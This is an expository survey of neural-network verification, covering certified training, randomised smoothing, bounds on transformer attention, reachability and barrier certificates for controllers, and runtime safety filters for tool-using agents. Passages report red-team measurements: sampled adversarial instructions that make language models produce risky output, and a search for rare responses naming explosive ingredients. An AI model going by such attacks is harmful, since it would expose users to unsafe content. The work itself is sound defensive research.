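The following results come from networks in the 2026 competition. Researchers trained them with MTL-IBP, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet has 200 kinds of object, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly.

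| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
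| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training lowers that accuracy by roughly ten percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and by more than thirty at 8/255. Few images remain undecided at 8/255, although the input set is larger, so training for that radius can evidently keep the bounds tight, but with a much greater loss of accuracy.

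The undecided images also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for the best settings of each training method. At the smaller radii, SABR generally gave better clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly stronger guarantees. The tuned methods beat the best earlier results by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by about two on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the methods performed almost equally well, and the original IBP was still among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. Progress at larger radii has therefore been slow since researchers introduced interval training.

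Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, which inflates the published accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. The results were worse every time, and they concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. The competition networks come from the same training library, so their accuracies may be inflated too.

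Extra verification time made little difference in these experiments. Cutting the CIFAR-10 time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the ranking of the best trade-offs unchanged. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Most of the images the verifier could certify evidently took little time, and the rest would have needed tighter bounds or far more splitting.

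### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the trained network, without analysing the network's inner layers. To label an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy, and returns the majority answer.

Suppose the network gives the label "cat" to a share p of all noisy copies of an image. An opponent who shifts the image by δ makes some noisy versions more likely and others less likely. Let r be the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one, and let s be 1 for versions that the network labels "cat" and 0 for the rest. For every λ ≥ 0,

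new share = average of s·r = λp + average of s·(r − λ) ≥ λp − average of max(0, λ − r),

where all the averages are over noisy copies of the original image. The last expression depends on the network only through p. Every λ gives a valid bound, so this is weak duality again, with a single multiplier for the one known fact about the network. The best λ gives

new share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most t, and |δ| is the Euclidean length of the shift. The right side stays above one half while |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no shorter shift can change the vote. If p is 0.9 and σ is 0.25, this radius is 0.32.

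Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, but sampling gives a lower limit on it. If the network answers "cat" on 9,152 of 10,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.9 with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The certificate for the radius of 0.32 then holds with the same confidence.

The method scales because it treats the network as a black box. Certifying an image takes a fixed number of ordinary runs, regardless of the architecture or the number of unstable neurons, and there is no relaxation gap to accumulate from layer to layer. The formula is also the best possible given only p, because a classifier with a flat boundary attains it exactly.

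The guarantee has several limits:

- It doesn't cover the original network. Anyone who deploys that network without the noise and the vote has no certificate, and the vote makes every prediction much more expensive.
- The network must recognise noisy images. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also tends to lower p and the accuracy of the vote.
- The radius limits the total length of a change, which is a weak restriction on each pixel when there are many. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a radius of 0.32 covers changes of only about 1.5/255 to all of them at once. For a VGG16 input with 150,528 values, the figure is about 0.2/255.
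- Each certificate may be wrong because of an unlucky sample. At 99% confidence per image, 10,000 certificates could include 100 false ones on average. A deployed vote also uses a finite sample, so it can occasionally return a different label from the one that the certificate covers.

A recipient who distrusts the sampling has to draw new noise and repeat the count, whereas anyone can recheck the multipliers of an ordinary dual certificate without random sampling.

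## What has been certified for transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can be harder to certify than much larger networks of other kinds, as the 2026 competition results for small vision transformers showed. Transformers add attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, whereas every multiplication in a feedforward layer has a fixed weight on one side.

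### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention head updates one position in the text by combining information from others. It computes a list of numbers called a query from the position it updates, and a key and a value from each position it reads. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products gives that position's score. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into attention weights,

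aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights.

A single attention head can compute a smooth version of the running example. Suppose the query is fixed and two positions hold the inputs x1 and x2, with scores 4x1 and 4x2 and values x1 and x2. The larger input gets more of the weight, so the output y is close to the maximum. It never exceeds the maximum, because it is a weighted average of the two inputs, so the specification y ≤ 1.2 holds on the unit square. Interval arithmetic can't prove this, because it bounds each weight separately and doesn't use the fact that they add up to 1. Each weight lies between 0.018 and 0.982, and adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 1.96.

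*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removes this error. Given limits on every score and a fixed coefficient for each position, it finds the largest softmax-weighted average of the coefficients. Raising a position's score raises the average if that position's coefficient is above the average, and lowers it if the coefficient is below. The maximum can therefore be reached with every score at one of its limits, where the positions with the largest coefficients take their upper limits and the rest take their lower limits. For n positions, this leaves n + 1 candidates to compare instead of 2ⁿ. In the example, both coefficients are at most 1, so the bound is 1.

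They also prove that no sound method can do better using only the score limits and the coefficients. Such a bound can still be loose, because it ignores the connection between a position's score and its value. Suppose x1 is fixed at 1 and x2 can be anything from 0 to 1. The score limits allow x2 to get half the weight, and its value can be as low as 0, so the method can prove only that y ≥ 0.5. But x2 gets half the weight only when it equals 1, so no input brings y down to 0.5. The true minimum is about 0.93, at x2 = 0.68.

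### Why the query–key product is hard to bound

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows how to find the exact worst case when the query is fixed. In the example, multiplying out the softmax shows that y falls below a proposed limit L exactly when

e⁴(1 − L) + e^(4x2)(x2 − L) < 0.

When there are more positions, each adds a term of this kind. No two terms share a variable, so a program can minimise each term separately and add up the results. If the total is not negative, the output cannot fall below L. A limit of 0.93 passes this test, but 0.94 fails. A search over L finds the exact worst case, and a checker only has to repeat the test for the final L. Ataei solved 17,280 such problems on the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in a median time of 0.13 seconds each.

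The problem becomes much harder when the query varies as well, because each score is then a sum of products of two unknowns. Ataei proves that it is NP-hard even with only two tokens and fixed values, when each token can be anywhere in a box. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each entry of the query and key is at one end of its range or the other, just as each point is in one group or the other, and the largest possible score determines how many links the best division has between its groups.

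Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even an approximate bound, within 0.5% of the output's range, for every such head once the score between the two tokens can vary by between 1.12 and 2. This variation is not extreme, since raising a score by 1 multiplies the position's weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

These theorems concern worst-case attention heads whose input tokens vary within boxes. They show that softmax alone doesn't make the problem hard, since it is easy when the attention scores vary independently within limits.

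### A relaxation with a known rate of error

When the query varies, Ataei uses a semidefinite relaxation. Its lifted matrix contains products of query and key entries, which determine the scores, and products of attention weights and token entries, which determine the output. The relaxation therefore keeps some of the connection between scores and values that Vertex-Softmax loses.

The exponential in softmax needs separate treatment. If t is the logarithm of a weight a, then a = e^t. The condition a ≥ e^t describes a convex set, so the relaxation can keep it exactly. It replaces a ≤ e^t with the condition that a is on or below the straight line joining the ends of the curve, much like the upper side of the ReLU's triangle. Over an interval of width w, the gap between the line and the curve is at most w²/8 times the curve's largest value. For small perturbations, w is proportional to their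 radius, so the gap shrinks with the square of the radius.

The relaxation's other errors shrink at least as fast. Halving a small radius therefore cuts the relaxation gap to about a quarter but only halves the range of possible outputs, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that range. Ataei proves that this rate holds for every head and that the relaxation cannot achieve a faster one in general. According to Ataei, nobody had previously established a rate for the bound-propagation methods that verifiers use on transformers.

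The experiments covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each token a head read could move in any direction by a given percentage of its length. The table shows the median relaxation gap as a percentage of the output's range. When the query varies, the true worst case is unknown, so Ataei measured the gap from the worst output a search found.

| Query | Largest change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic relaxation |
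|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic relaxation was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It took a median of 10 to 22 seconds per problem, while the other two methods took less than a second. In these comparisons, each head had only five input tokens. When the conic relaxation was run with 13 tokens and a varying query, its median time rose to more than six minutes.

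In 230 of 60,154 problems in a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver reported an optimum below an attainable value. Ataei therefore recomputes the bound from the solver's multipliers, as Chiu and Zhang do, and adds an allowance for rounding error. On GPT-2, this raised the bound by a negligible amount.

Each of these certificates bounds how far one attention head's output can move in one chosen direction when the head's inputs change. It doesn't cover the other heads, the feedforward layers or the choice of the next token, so it guarantees nothing about the text that GPT-2 writes.

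Extending the guarantee to the whole model means bounding many operations in sequence, and verifiers usually bound each one separately. Layer normalisation shows how much this can loosen the bounds. It rescales a token's numbers to a standard spread, which requires adding up their squares. If the changes to d numbers have a Euclidean length of at most ρ, the squared changes add up to at most ρ². A verifier that bounds each square separately allows each one to reach ρ², so its bound on the sum is dρ². In GPT-2 small, the corresponding overestimate is a factor of 767. Ataei also ran CROWN on the part of a transformer block's behaviour that a linear approximation misses, and its bounds were typically more than 100 times the true maximum.

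### Verifiers for whole small transformers

Verifiers that handle complete transformers usually replace each product with a plane. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two planes are valid upper bounds:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

The first plane is tighter when q is smaller than k, and the second when q is larger. An earlier verifier, CROWN-BaF, always used planes of the first kind. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use both. They write the smaller of two planes A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), then replace the ReLU with a line of slope α between 0 and 1. The result is a mixture of the two planes that is valid for every α, so gradient descent can choose a slope for each product to suit the specification, as in α-CROWN.

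The tests used classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The networks had one to six layers, with 512 numbers per token, and the tests also included TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The input set let the embedding of one word change, with the absolute changes to its entries adding up to at most ε. The largest ε that the new method could verify was up to 3.6 times that of CROWN-BaF on six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. On one-layer networks the two methods performed about equally well.

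These ratios compare two verifiers, so they don't measure how many reviews have a useful guarantee. A guarantee for a given ε covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding is within ε of the original word's.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi do report certified rates, but for much smaller image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. These networks have one attention block and no layer normalisation. The networks in the last two rows of the table also have a feedforward part after the attention. For these, the verifier computes both the CROWN bound and the new bound for each wrong label and uses the better one.

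| Classifier | Largest pixel change | CROWN | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, all ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST rates are calculated over only the images that the network classifies correctly. The other two are calculated over all images, of which the networks classify 70.8% and 34.6% correctly. Better softmax bounds help, but on the harder tasks most images still have no certificate, even though the transformers are tiny.

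The six-layer review classifiers and TinyBERT appear to be about the largest complete transformers with certificates of this kind. These models classify texts and don't generate them.

### From embeddings to prompts

A ball or box around an embedding is a convenient input set, but almost none of its points correspond to a token, since the vocabulary is finite. A guarantee about text can cover a list of permitted word substitutions or, more ambitiously, every prompt up to some length.

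If substitution lists give each of 20 words nine permitted versions, there are about 10¹⁹ possible sentences. For one attention head, Ataei can still find the exact worst case. The method applies the fixed-query test to each permitted version of the query, choosing the worst version of every other word separately. This takes only about 1,500 scores. The method doesn't extend directly to a deep network, because later layers receive mixtures of many words' values instead of items from short lists.

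Verifiers for whole networks can enclose each word's list of allowed substitutes in a box. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and up to eight close synonyms. A guarantee for these boxes covers every combination of substitutions, but verification may fail because of points in the boxes that match no word.

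Training can make such guarantees easier to obtain. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a penalty on upper bounds for the network's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its sensitivity to the input changes. The paper's bound on the effect of word substitutions has a linear and a quadratic term, and penalising both improved certified accuracy under these substitutions by up to 23.4% compared with earlier methods.

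A guarantee for all prompts is much more demanding. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try a number of prompts proportional to this total. A verifier that uses the weights avoids this limit and could in principle enclose the whole vocabulary in one box at every position. But that box would be far larger than the changes in Ataei's tests, where moving tokens by 1% already made CROWN's error on a single head twice the output's range.

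Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine for which verification methods already exist. Their construction starts from a one-layer transformer. They also give a statistical test of whether an automaton's distribution over texts is close to the model's. A guarantee that relies on this test therefore holds only with a stated confidence.

Long contexts are also difficult to certify. Xie and Alanwar observe that sound verifiers for sequence models process inputs of a given length and need more computation as that length grows. They avoid this for models such as Mamba, which keep all their information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Suppose one number h in that memory changes to 0.9h + u at each token, where u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If h starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range, so the same interval bounds h for contexts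 of any length.

The researchers' certificates cover a document that follows any number of copies of a passage, with each copy perturbed separately. After training for this purpose, small minGRU networks kept nearly the same certified accuracy on one task with these contexts as without them. When the context could be any sequence of tokens from a given set, the bounds were informative mainly if the set contained only one token.

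This argument doesn't carry over to attention, because a head compares each new query with every earlier key and so has no fixed-size memory. Length alone need not be a problem for a single head, though. Ataei has a simpler certificate whose error is proportional to the radius instead of its square, and it takes 1.4 seconds for a million positions once the score limits are known.

### Bounds on the probability of a harmful response

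Text generation also changes what the specification must describe, from a single output to a whole response. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Whether the response is harmful depends on its meaning, which no linear inequality on the model's scores can express.

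Two recent methods fix the prompt and use an oracle, a program that labels each response as acceptable or not. The verifier then needs no relaxation, because one run of the model gives the next token's probabilities directly. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Verification is still difficult because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

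*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores these responses as a tree. Each run of the model extends one partial response by every possible next token, and the oracle labels the responses that are complete. Suppose that, among the complete responses found so far, the acceptable ones have a total probability of 0.90 and the harmful ones 0.02. The remaining 0.08 belongs to unexplored branches, so the probability of a harmful response is between 0.02 and 0.10. Bounds computed this way are valid whenever the search stops. BEAVER always explores the most probable branch next, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method can settle every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs.

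Researchers tested BEAVER on five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. With the same budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampling. The researchers also sampled adversarial instructions to place around the same requests. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every task and model, at least 42% of such instructions make the model risky.

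Proving that a prompt is safe takes much more work than proving that it is risky. A few harmful responses with high probability can show that harm is common, but proving that the probability of harm is below one in a thousand requires finding acceptable responses whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9%. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9, no 100-token response has a probability above 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the verifier must examine more than 37,000 responses, and in practice many more.

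Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, focus on finding rare harmful responses. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction that indicates harm. Their search prioritises branches that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. A misleading direction can affect only how many harmful responses the search finds. The total probability of the harmful responses found is always a valid lower bound on the probability of harm.

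In one test, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle flagged any response that contained one of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no flagged response. The guided search proved that the probability of one was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Nazeri and colleagues rely on sampling for the upper limit, which was 5.2% in a 95% confidence interval.

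The largest model tested was Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. On a similar prompt, the best lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the corresponding upper bound from sampling was 28%. These bounds are too far apart to show whether the model is safe on that prompt.

A certificate of this kind can be a list of responses, which anyone with the model's weights can check by recomputing their probabilities. It applies to one prompt, one oracle and one way of drawing tokens. For example, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, reduced the bound for Llama 3.2 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. BEAVER's results on models with 70 billion parameters therefore show that sound bounds are possible at that scale, but not that anyone has certified such a model for all prompts.

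### Compact proofs from a network's mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, the same task as in the running example, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The proofs start from an explanation of how a particular network works, which comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of trained weights to find the algorithm they implement. The bounds cover average accuracy over inputs, not the worst case.

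One valid proof is to run the network on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, this takes about 17 million runs. A compact proof uses the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. Suppose a head gives the number n a score of 4n and copies the numbers it attends to. If the largest number exceeds each of the other three by at least 1, its attention weight is at least

1/(1 + 3e⁻⁴),

or about 0.95. This one calculation covers every such input, whatever the numbers are.

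Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and more faithful explanations of the network gave tighter bounds.

Such an explanation is only approximate, because a trained network's actual scores differ from the simple pattern by small, unstructured errors. Checking these errors one by one makes a proof long, while assuming that they all take their worst values together makes the bound loose. Gross and colleagues identify the way such errors compound as a key challenge for the approach. CROWN's bounds on GPT-2's blocks are loose for a similar reason, because they add up worst cases that no single input can produce together.

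## Certificates for systems that act over many steps

When a network controls a system, each output changes the system's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A bound on one output therefore doesn't limit where the system may be after a hundred steps.

### How errors build up in a loop

A water tank is a simple example. Let x be the water level, and let an inflow w between 0 and 0.2 arrive at each step. A controller with one ReLU opens a drain, so the next level is

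x′ = x + w − 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The level starts between 0 and 0.6, and any level of 1 or more is unsafe. From 0.6 with full inflow, the level rises to 0.75, then 0.825, then 0.8625. It approaches 0.9 but never passes it, so the tank is safe.

Interval arithmetic can't prove this. Its limits on the drain's first output, 0 and 0.05, are exact, but it then combines the highest level with the smallest outflow, even though a high level always opens the drain. The upper limit on the level therefore rises by 0.2 at every step, reaching 1 after two steps and 2.6 after ten. As in the running example, the error arises because x occurs both inside and outside the ReLU. In a loop, each step also starts from the previous step's overestimate.

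Better tools track how the controller's output depends on the state. At each time step they compute a reachable set, a region that contains every state the system could be in. They must still enclose the true set in a simpler shape, so some error remains and can grow.

### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual ARCH competition for such tools. Four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and their verdicts hardly changed. The systems had 2 to 12 state variables. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, whereas verifiers of single outputs have handled networks with over 100 million parameters.

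The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the specifications. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
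| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller starting set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Smaller starting set only | Not proved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | – | Smaller starting set only |

No tool solved the full docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach proved the specification after halving the range of starting speeds. The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded on this problem only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width.

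The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, so the difference in their times comes from training. The robust one learned from whole sets of states instead of single points.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that controllers react continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds meets the specification, while immrax found that the same network violates it when reacting continuously. A proof of this kind therefore applies only to the controller timing used in the analysis.

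Tools can also work backwards, from unsafe states to the starting states that lead to them. Albool and Shoukry (2026) note in *BernBRS* that one earlier method encloses each step's set in a single box, which can fit loosely. Their method splits the input space into many regions. They applied it to a linearised model of a simulated running robot and to a network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT. The guarantees hold for these substitutes, and only experiments connect the substitutes to the original systems.

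### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it unnecessary to follow the system through time. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x and satisfies three conditions:

1. B is at most 0 at every starting state.
2. B is above 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after one more step.

B starts at or below 0 and no step can raise it above 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The guarantee holds for any number of steps, even though a checker examines only one step. The surface where B changes sign separates every reachable state from every unsafe one.

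For the tank, B(x) = x − 0.9 works. It is at most −0.3 at the start and at least 0.1 at unsafe levels. For the third condition, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below x − 0.5, so

x′ ≤ x + 0.2 − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.45,

which is at most 0.9 whenever x is. This is a bound on a single pass through the controller, so the relaxations described earlier can prove it for larger networks.

The third condition is awkward to optimise because it is an "if–then" statement. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger condition, B(x′) ≤ λB(x) at every safe state, for some constant λ between 0 and 1. For a fixed λ this is linear in B, so a program can search for B with convex optimisation. In the tank example, x − 0.9 satisfies it with λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, B must never rise, so x − 0.9 fails because an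 empty tank fills up, but ReLU(x − 0.9) still satisfies the condition.

A barrier covers only the unsafe states that its designers listed. If levels from 0.85 upwards also become unsafe, no barrier exists for the tank, since full inflow takes the level past 0.85 in three steps, so the controller itself has to change. Lv and colleagues repair the barrier, and if necessary the controller, only in a region around a new obstacle. They then check that B stays at most 0 when the system enters or leaves that region. On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded, taking tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch usually failed. The repaired controllers' reward was 16.2% lower on average.

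### The dual of a barrier

*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) explains the dual problem with a system of four states. The system can move from state 1 to state 2, and from there to state 3 or 4. State 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. With λ = 1, a barrier would need B₂ ≤ B₁, B₃ ≤ B₂ and B₄ ≤ B₂, but also B₄ > B₁, which is impossible.

The dual problem is to find a flow along the transitions. One unit enters at state 1 and leaves at state 4, and at every other state the inflow equals the outflow. Here the flow runs from state 1 to 2 to 4, which is the unsafe path.

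A barrier and a flow cannot both exist, which is another instance of weak duality. If both did, the sum over transitions of the flow times the change in B would be at most zero, because B never rises along a transition. But the values of B at intermediate states cancel in this sum, leaving B₄ − B₁, which is positive for a barrier. If the last transition ran from 4 to 2 instead, no flow could reach state 4, and a barrier could assign 1 to state 4 and 0 to the others.

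When the states are continuous, the flow becomes a measure that records how much time trajectories spend in each region. Prajna and Rantzer use a separating hyperplane to prove that such a measure exists whenever no smooth barrier does, and that the measure implies an unsafe trajectory. For smooth continuous-time systems on a closed and bounded region, a barrier therefore exists exactly when the system is safe. The theorem also requires some smooth function to decrease strictly along every trajectory in the region, a condition similar to Slater's. This condition fails if the region contains a resting point, though the analysis can sometimes leave out a small area around that point.

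In discrete time, any safe system has a barrier that equals 0 on reachable states and 1 elsewhere, but writing it down requires knowing which states are reachable. Programs therefore search among simpler functions, and may find no barrier even when the system is safe. For polynomial systems, Prajna and Rantzer suggest sum-of-squares programming. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Autonomous System via Occupation Measures* (2019) starts from occupation measures instead, and solves a series of semidefinite programs whose upper bounds converge to the optimum.

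### When chance affects each step

Random disturbances can make every state reachable, so no barrier exists and the best available guarantee is a small probability of harm. Suppose that at each step a controller halves an error with probability 2/3, and otherwise the error doubles. The error starts at 0.1 and is unsafe at 0.8 or more.

The average next error is (2/3)(e/2) + (1/3)(2e) = e, so on average the error never grows. A quantity whose average next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale. If a supermartingale V is never negative, is at most α at the start and is at least β at every unsafe state, then

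chance of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ α/β.

To prove this, we stop each run when it first becomes unsafe. The average of V is still at most α, so by Markov's inequality V reaches β in at most a fraction α/β of runs. In the example, V is the error and the bound is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, which is also the exact probability.

Many systems carry some risk at every step, so they are almost certain to fail eventually. A certificate for such a system can cover a fixed number of steps instead. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the chance of harm within T steps is at most (α + cT)/β.

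In slides on learned certificates, the Topos Institute (2026) gives a stricter condition that requires V to fall by at least ε on average at every state in a chosen region. Because a non-negative V cannot fall forever, the system must also leave that region, after at most α/ε steps on average.

### Learning the function

People once had to guess the form of a barrier or supermartingale, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, but a neural network can represent a much wider range of functions. The Topos Institute's slides show how to turn each condition into a training loss. For the condition that V ≥ β on unsafe states, the loss is the sum of max(0, β − V(x)) over sampled unsafe states, so it is zero only if every sampled state meets the condition.

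States outside the sample may still violate it, so a verifier has to check the trained function. The subtitle that Barrett and colleagues chose for their article, "Learn but verify", describes this division of labour. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), the procedure is a loop:

1. A learner trains a candidate function on a finite set of states.
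2. A verifier searches for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training set and returns to step 1.
4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists, or when time runs out.

For the tank, suppose the learner proposes B(x) = x − 0.8. The verifier finds that a level of 0.8 can rise to 0.85. With this counterexample in the training set, the learner raises the threshold. Any threshold of at least 0.9 but below 1 passes.

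Like multipliers, a candidate certificate can come from an untrusted source. In *BarrierBench* (2025), language models propose the formulas. According to *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), the learner often trains the controller as well, which makes a certificate easier to find. The paper also describes a check that takes less computation, runs during operation, and covers only the states the system could soon reach, though it gives a warning rather than a guarantee in advance.

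The difficulty of checking neural certificates has limited their size. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, reported that the computation required by common verifiers grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and that exact tools handled fewer than 200 neurons. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses a faster method of checking. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so that the certificate is valid as soon as training converges. Its networks had ten neurons or fewer per layer, and the size they needed depended more on the complexity of the system's motion than on the number of state variables.

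Certification can scale to far larger systems if they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers any variable in the next state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, using only queries to a simulator. The method also requires that raising an unsafe state never makes it safe. The tank satisfies both conditions. One simulated step from 0.9 with full inflow ends at 0.9, so by monotonicity a step from any level up to 0.9, with any inflow, ends no higher than 0.9. A few trials can therefore prove a guarantee, but only if the engineers already know that the system is monotone.

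### Software agents

An agent built on a language model also acts in a loop. It reads a transcript, calls a tool that might edit files or send payments, and adds the tool's output to the transcript. To write a barrier B for it, engineers would need to define a state that includes everything that affects what happens next, including files, permissions and outside accounts. They would also need a rule for how each tool call changes that state, a precise set of unsafe states, and a proof that no permitted call takes B above 0.

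Such a certificate is possible for narrow harms. Suppose the unsafe event is deleting a database, and deletion requires a password. Let B be 1 if the agent has the password or the database is gone, and 0 otherwise. The one-step condition requires that no permitted tool call reveals the password and no call made without the password deletes the database. Engineers could try to prove both from the tools' code, without analysing the language model.

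*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) develops a probabilistic version. It reduces the transcript to a short list of true-or-false facts, such as "holds write capability". A filter lists the types of tool call the agent may make in each resulting state. The agent may always halt and hand control to a human.

Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For k ≥ 1, let Vₖ(s) be the largest expected value of Vₖ₋₁ after one permitted call from state s, over all transition probabilities consistent with past logs. Vₖ(s) is an upper bound on the chance of harm within k calls. If k is the number of calls remaining, Vₖ is a supermartingale whichever permitted calls the agent makes, so the bound still holds if a different model chooses them.

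The method relies on four assumptions:

- The listed facts and the chosen call determine the probabilities of what happens next, and the rest of the transcript adds nothing.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- Halting is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.

Engineers must also list every possible result of each call, including results that never appear in the logs. In a file-system sandbox, the filter remained sound against a hazard missing from the logs, while a method that relied on the observed frequencies certified an unsafe system. Seven agents, six of them built on open-weight models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes with the filter in place.

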